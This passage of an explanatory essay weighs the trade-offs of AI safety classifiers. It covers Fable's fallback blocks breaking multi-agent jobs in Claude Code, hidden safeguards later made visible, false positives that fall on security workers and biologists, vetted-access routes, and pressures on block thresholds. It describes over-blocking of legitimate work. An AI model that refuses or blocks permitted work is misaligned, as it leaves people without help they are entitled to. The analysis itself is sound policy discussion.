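Fable's fallback to a weaker model was meant to be mild, and in a chat window it usually was. In the outside test, however, Fable ran through Claude Code, where a block produced an error message instead of the weaker model's answer. According to the test's report, one such error can stop a larger job involving several agents, so a classifier decision that would give a chat user a slightly worse answer can lose someone running agents a night's work.

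Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected them. Fable 5 initially had hidden safeguards against helping develop frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, made them visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers it. But honest users can't complain about a block they don't know about, so the provider loses one of its best ways of finding errors.

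### Who bears the errors

Most people who use a chatbot for email or mathematics will rarely notice these safeguards. False positives fall on people whose ordinary work looks like misuse, including penetration testers, virologists, nurses and programmers who write low-level code. Some of them do the defensive work that the safeguards are supposed to protect. If a hospital's security team has to use a weaker model while criminals find a jailbreak, the hospital may be less safe.

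Large organisations have more options when their legitimate requests are flagged. They can apply for vetted access to Claude Mythos through Anthropic's programmes for security and life sciences. Pogorelec notes that enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the security programme. A student or freelance programmer is more likely to have to accept the weaker answer or change provider.

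Missed misuse harms yet another group of people. The victims of a ransomware attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, so they can't influence its safeguards by switching to a competitor. In anti-doping, by contrast, both kinds of error can harm clean athletes. A missed doper can take their medal and a false charge can end their career, so they have reason to want a fair balance.

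An AI provider has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, because it hears from blocked customers immediately but may never hear from the victims of misuse. Government pressure can have the opposite effect. In June, it led Anthropic to accept more false alarms in coding to block a technique that gave attackers little help. Anthropic's figures from August and November show how far blocks fell in biology and cybersecurity, but not which users benefited. Separate figures for students, security workers and biologists would make it much easier to judge whether the remaining errors affect people who can tolerate them.
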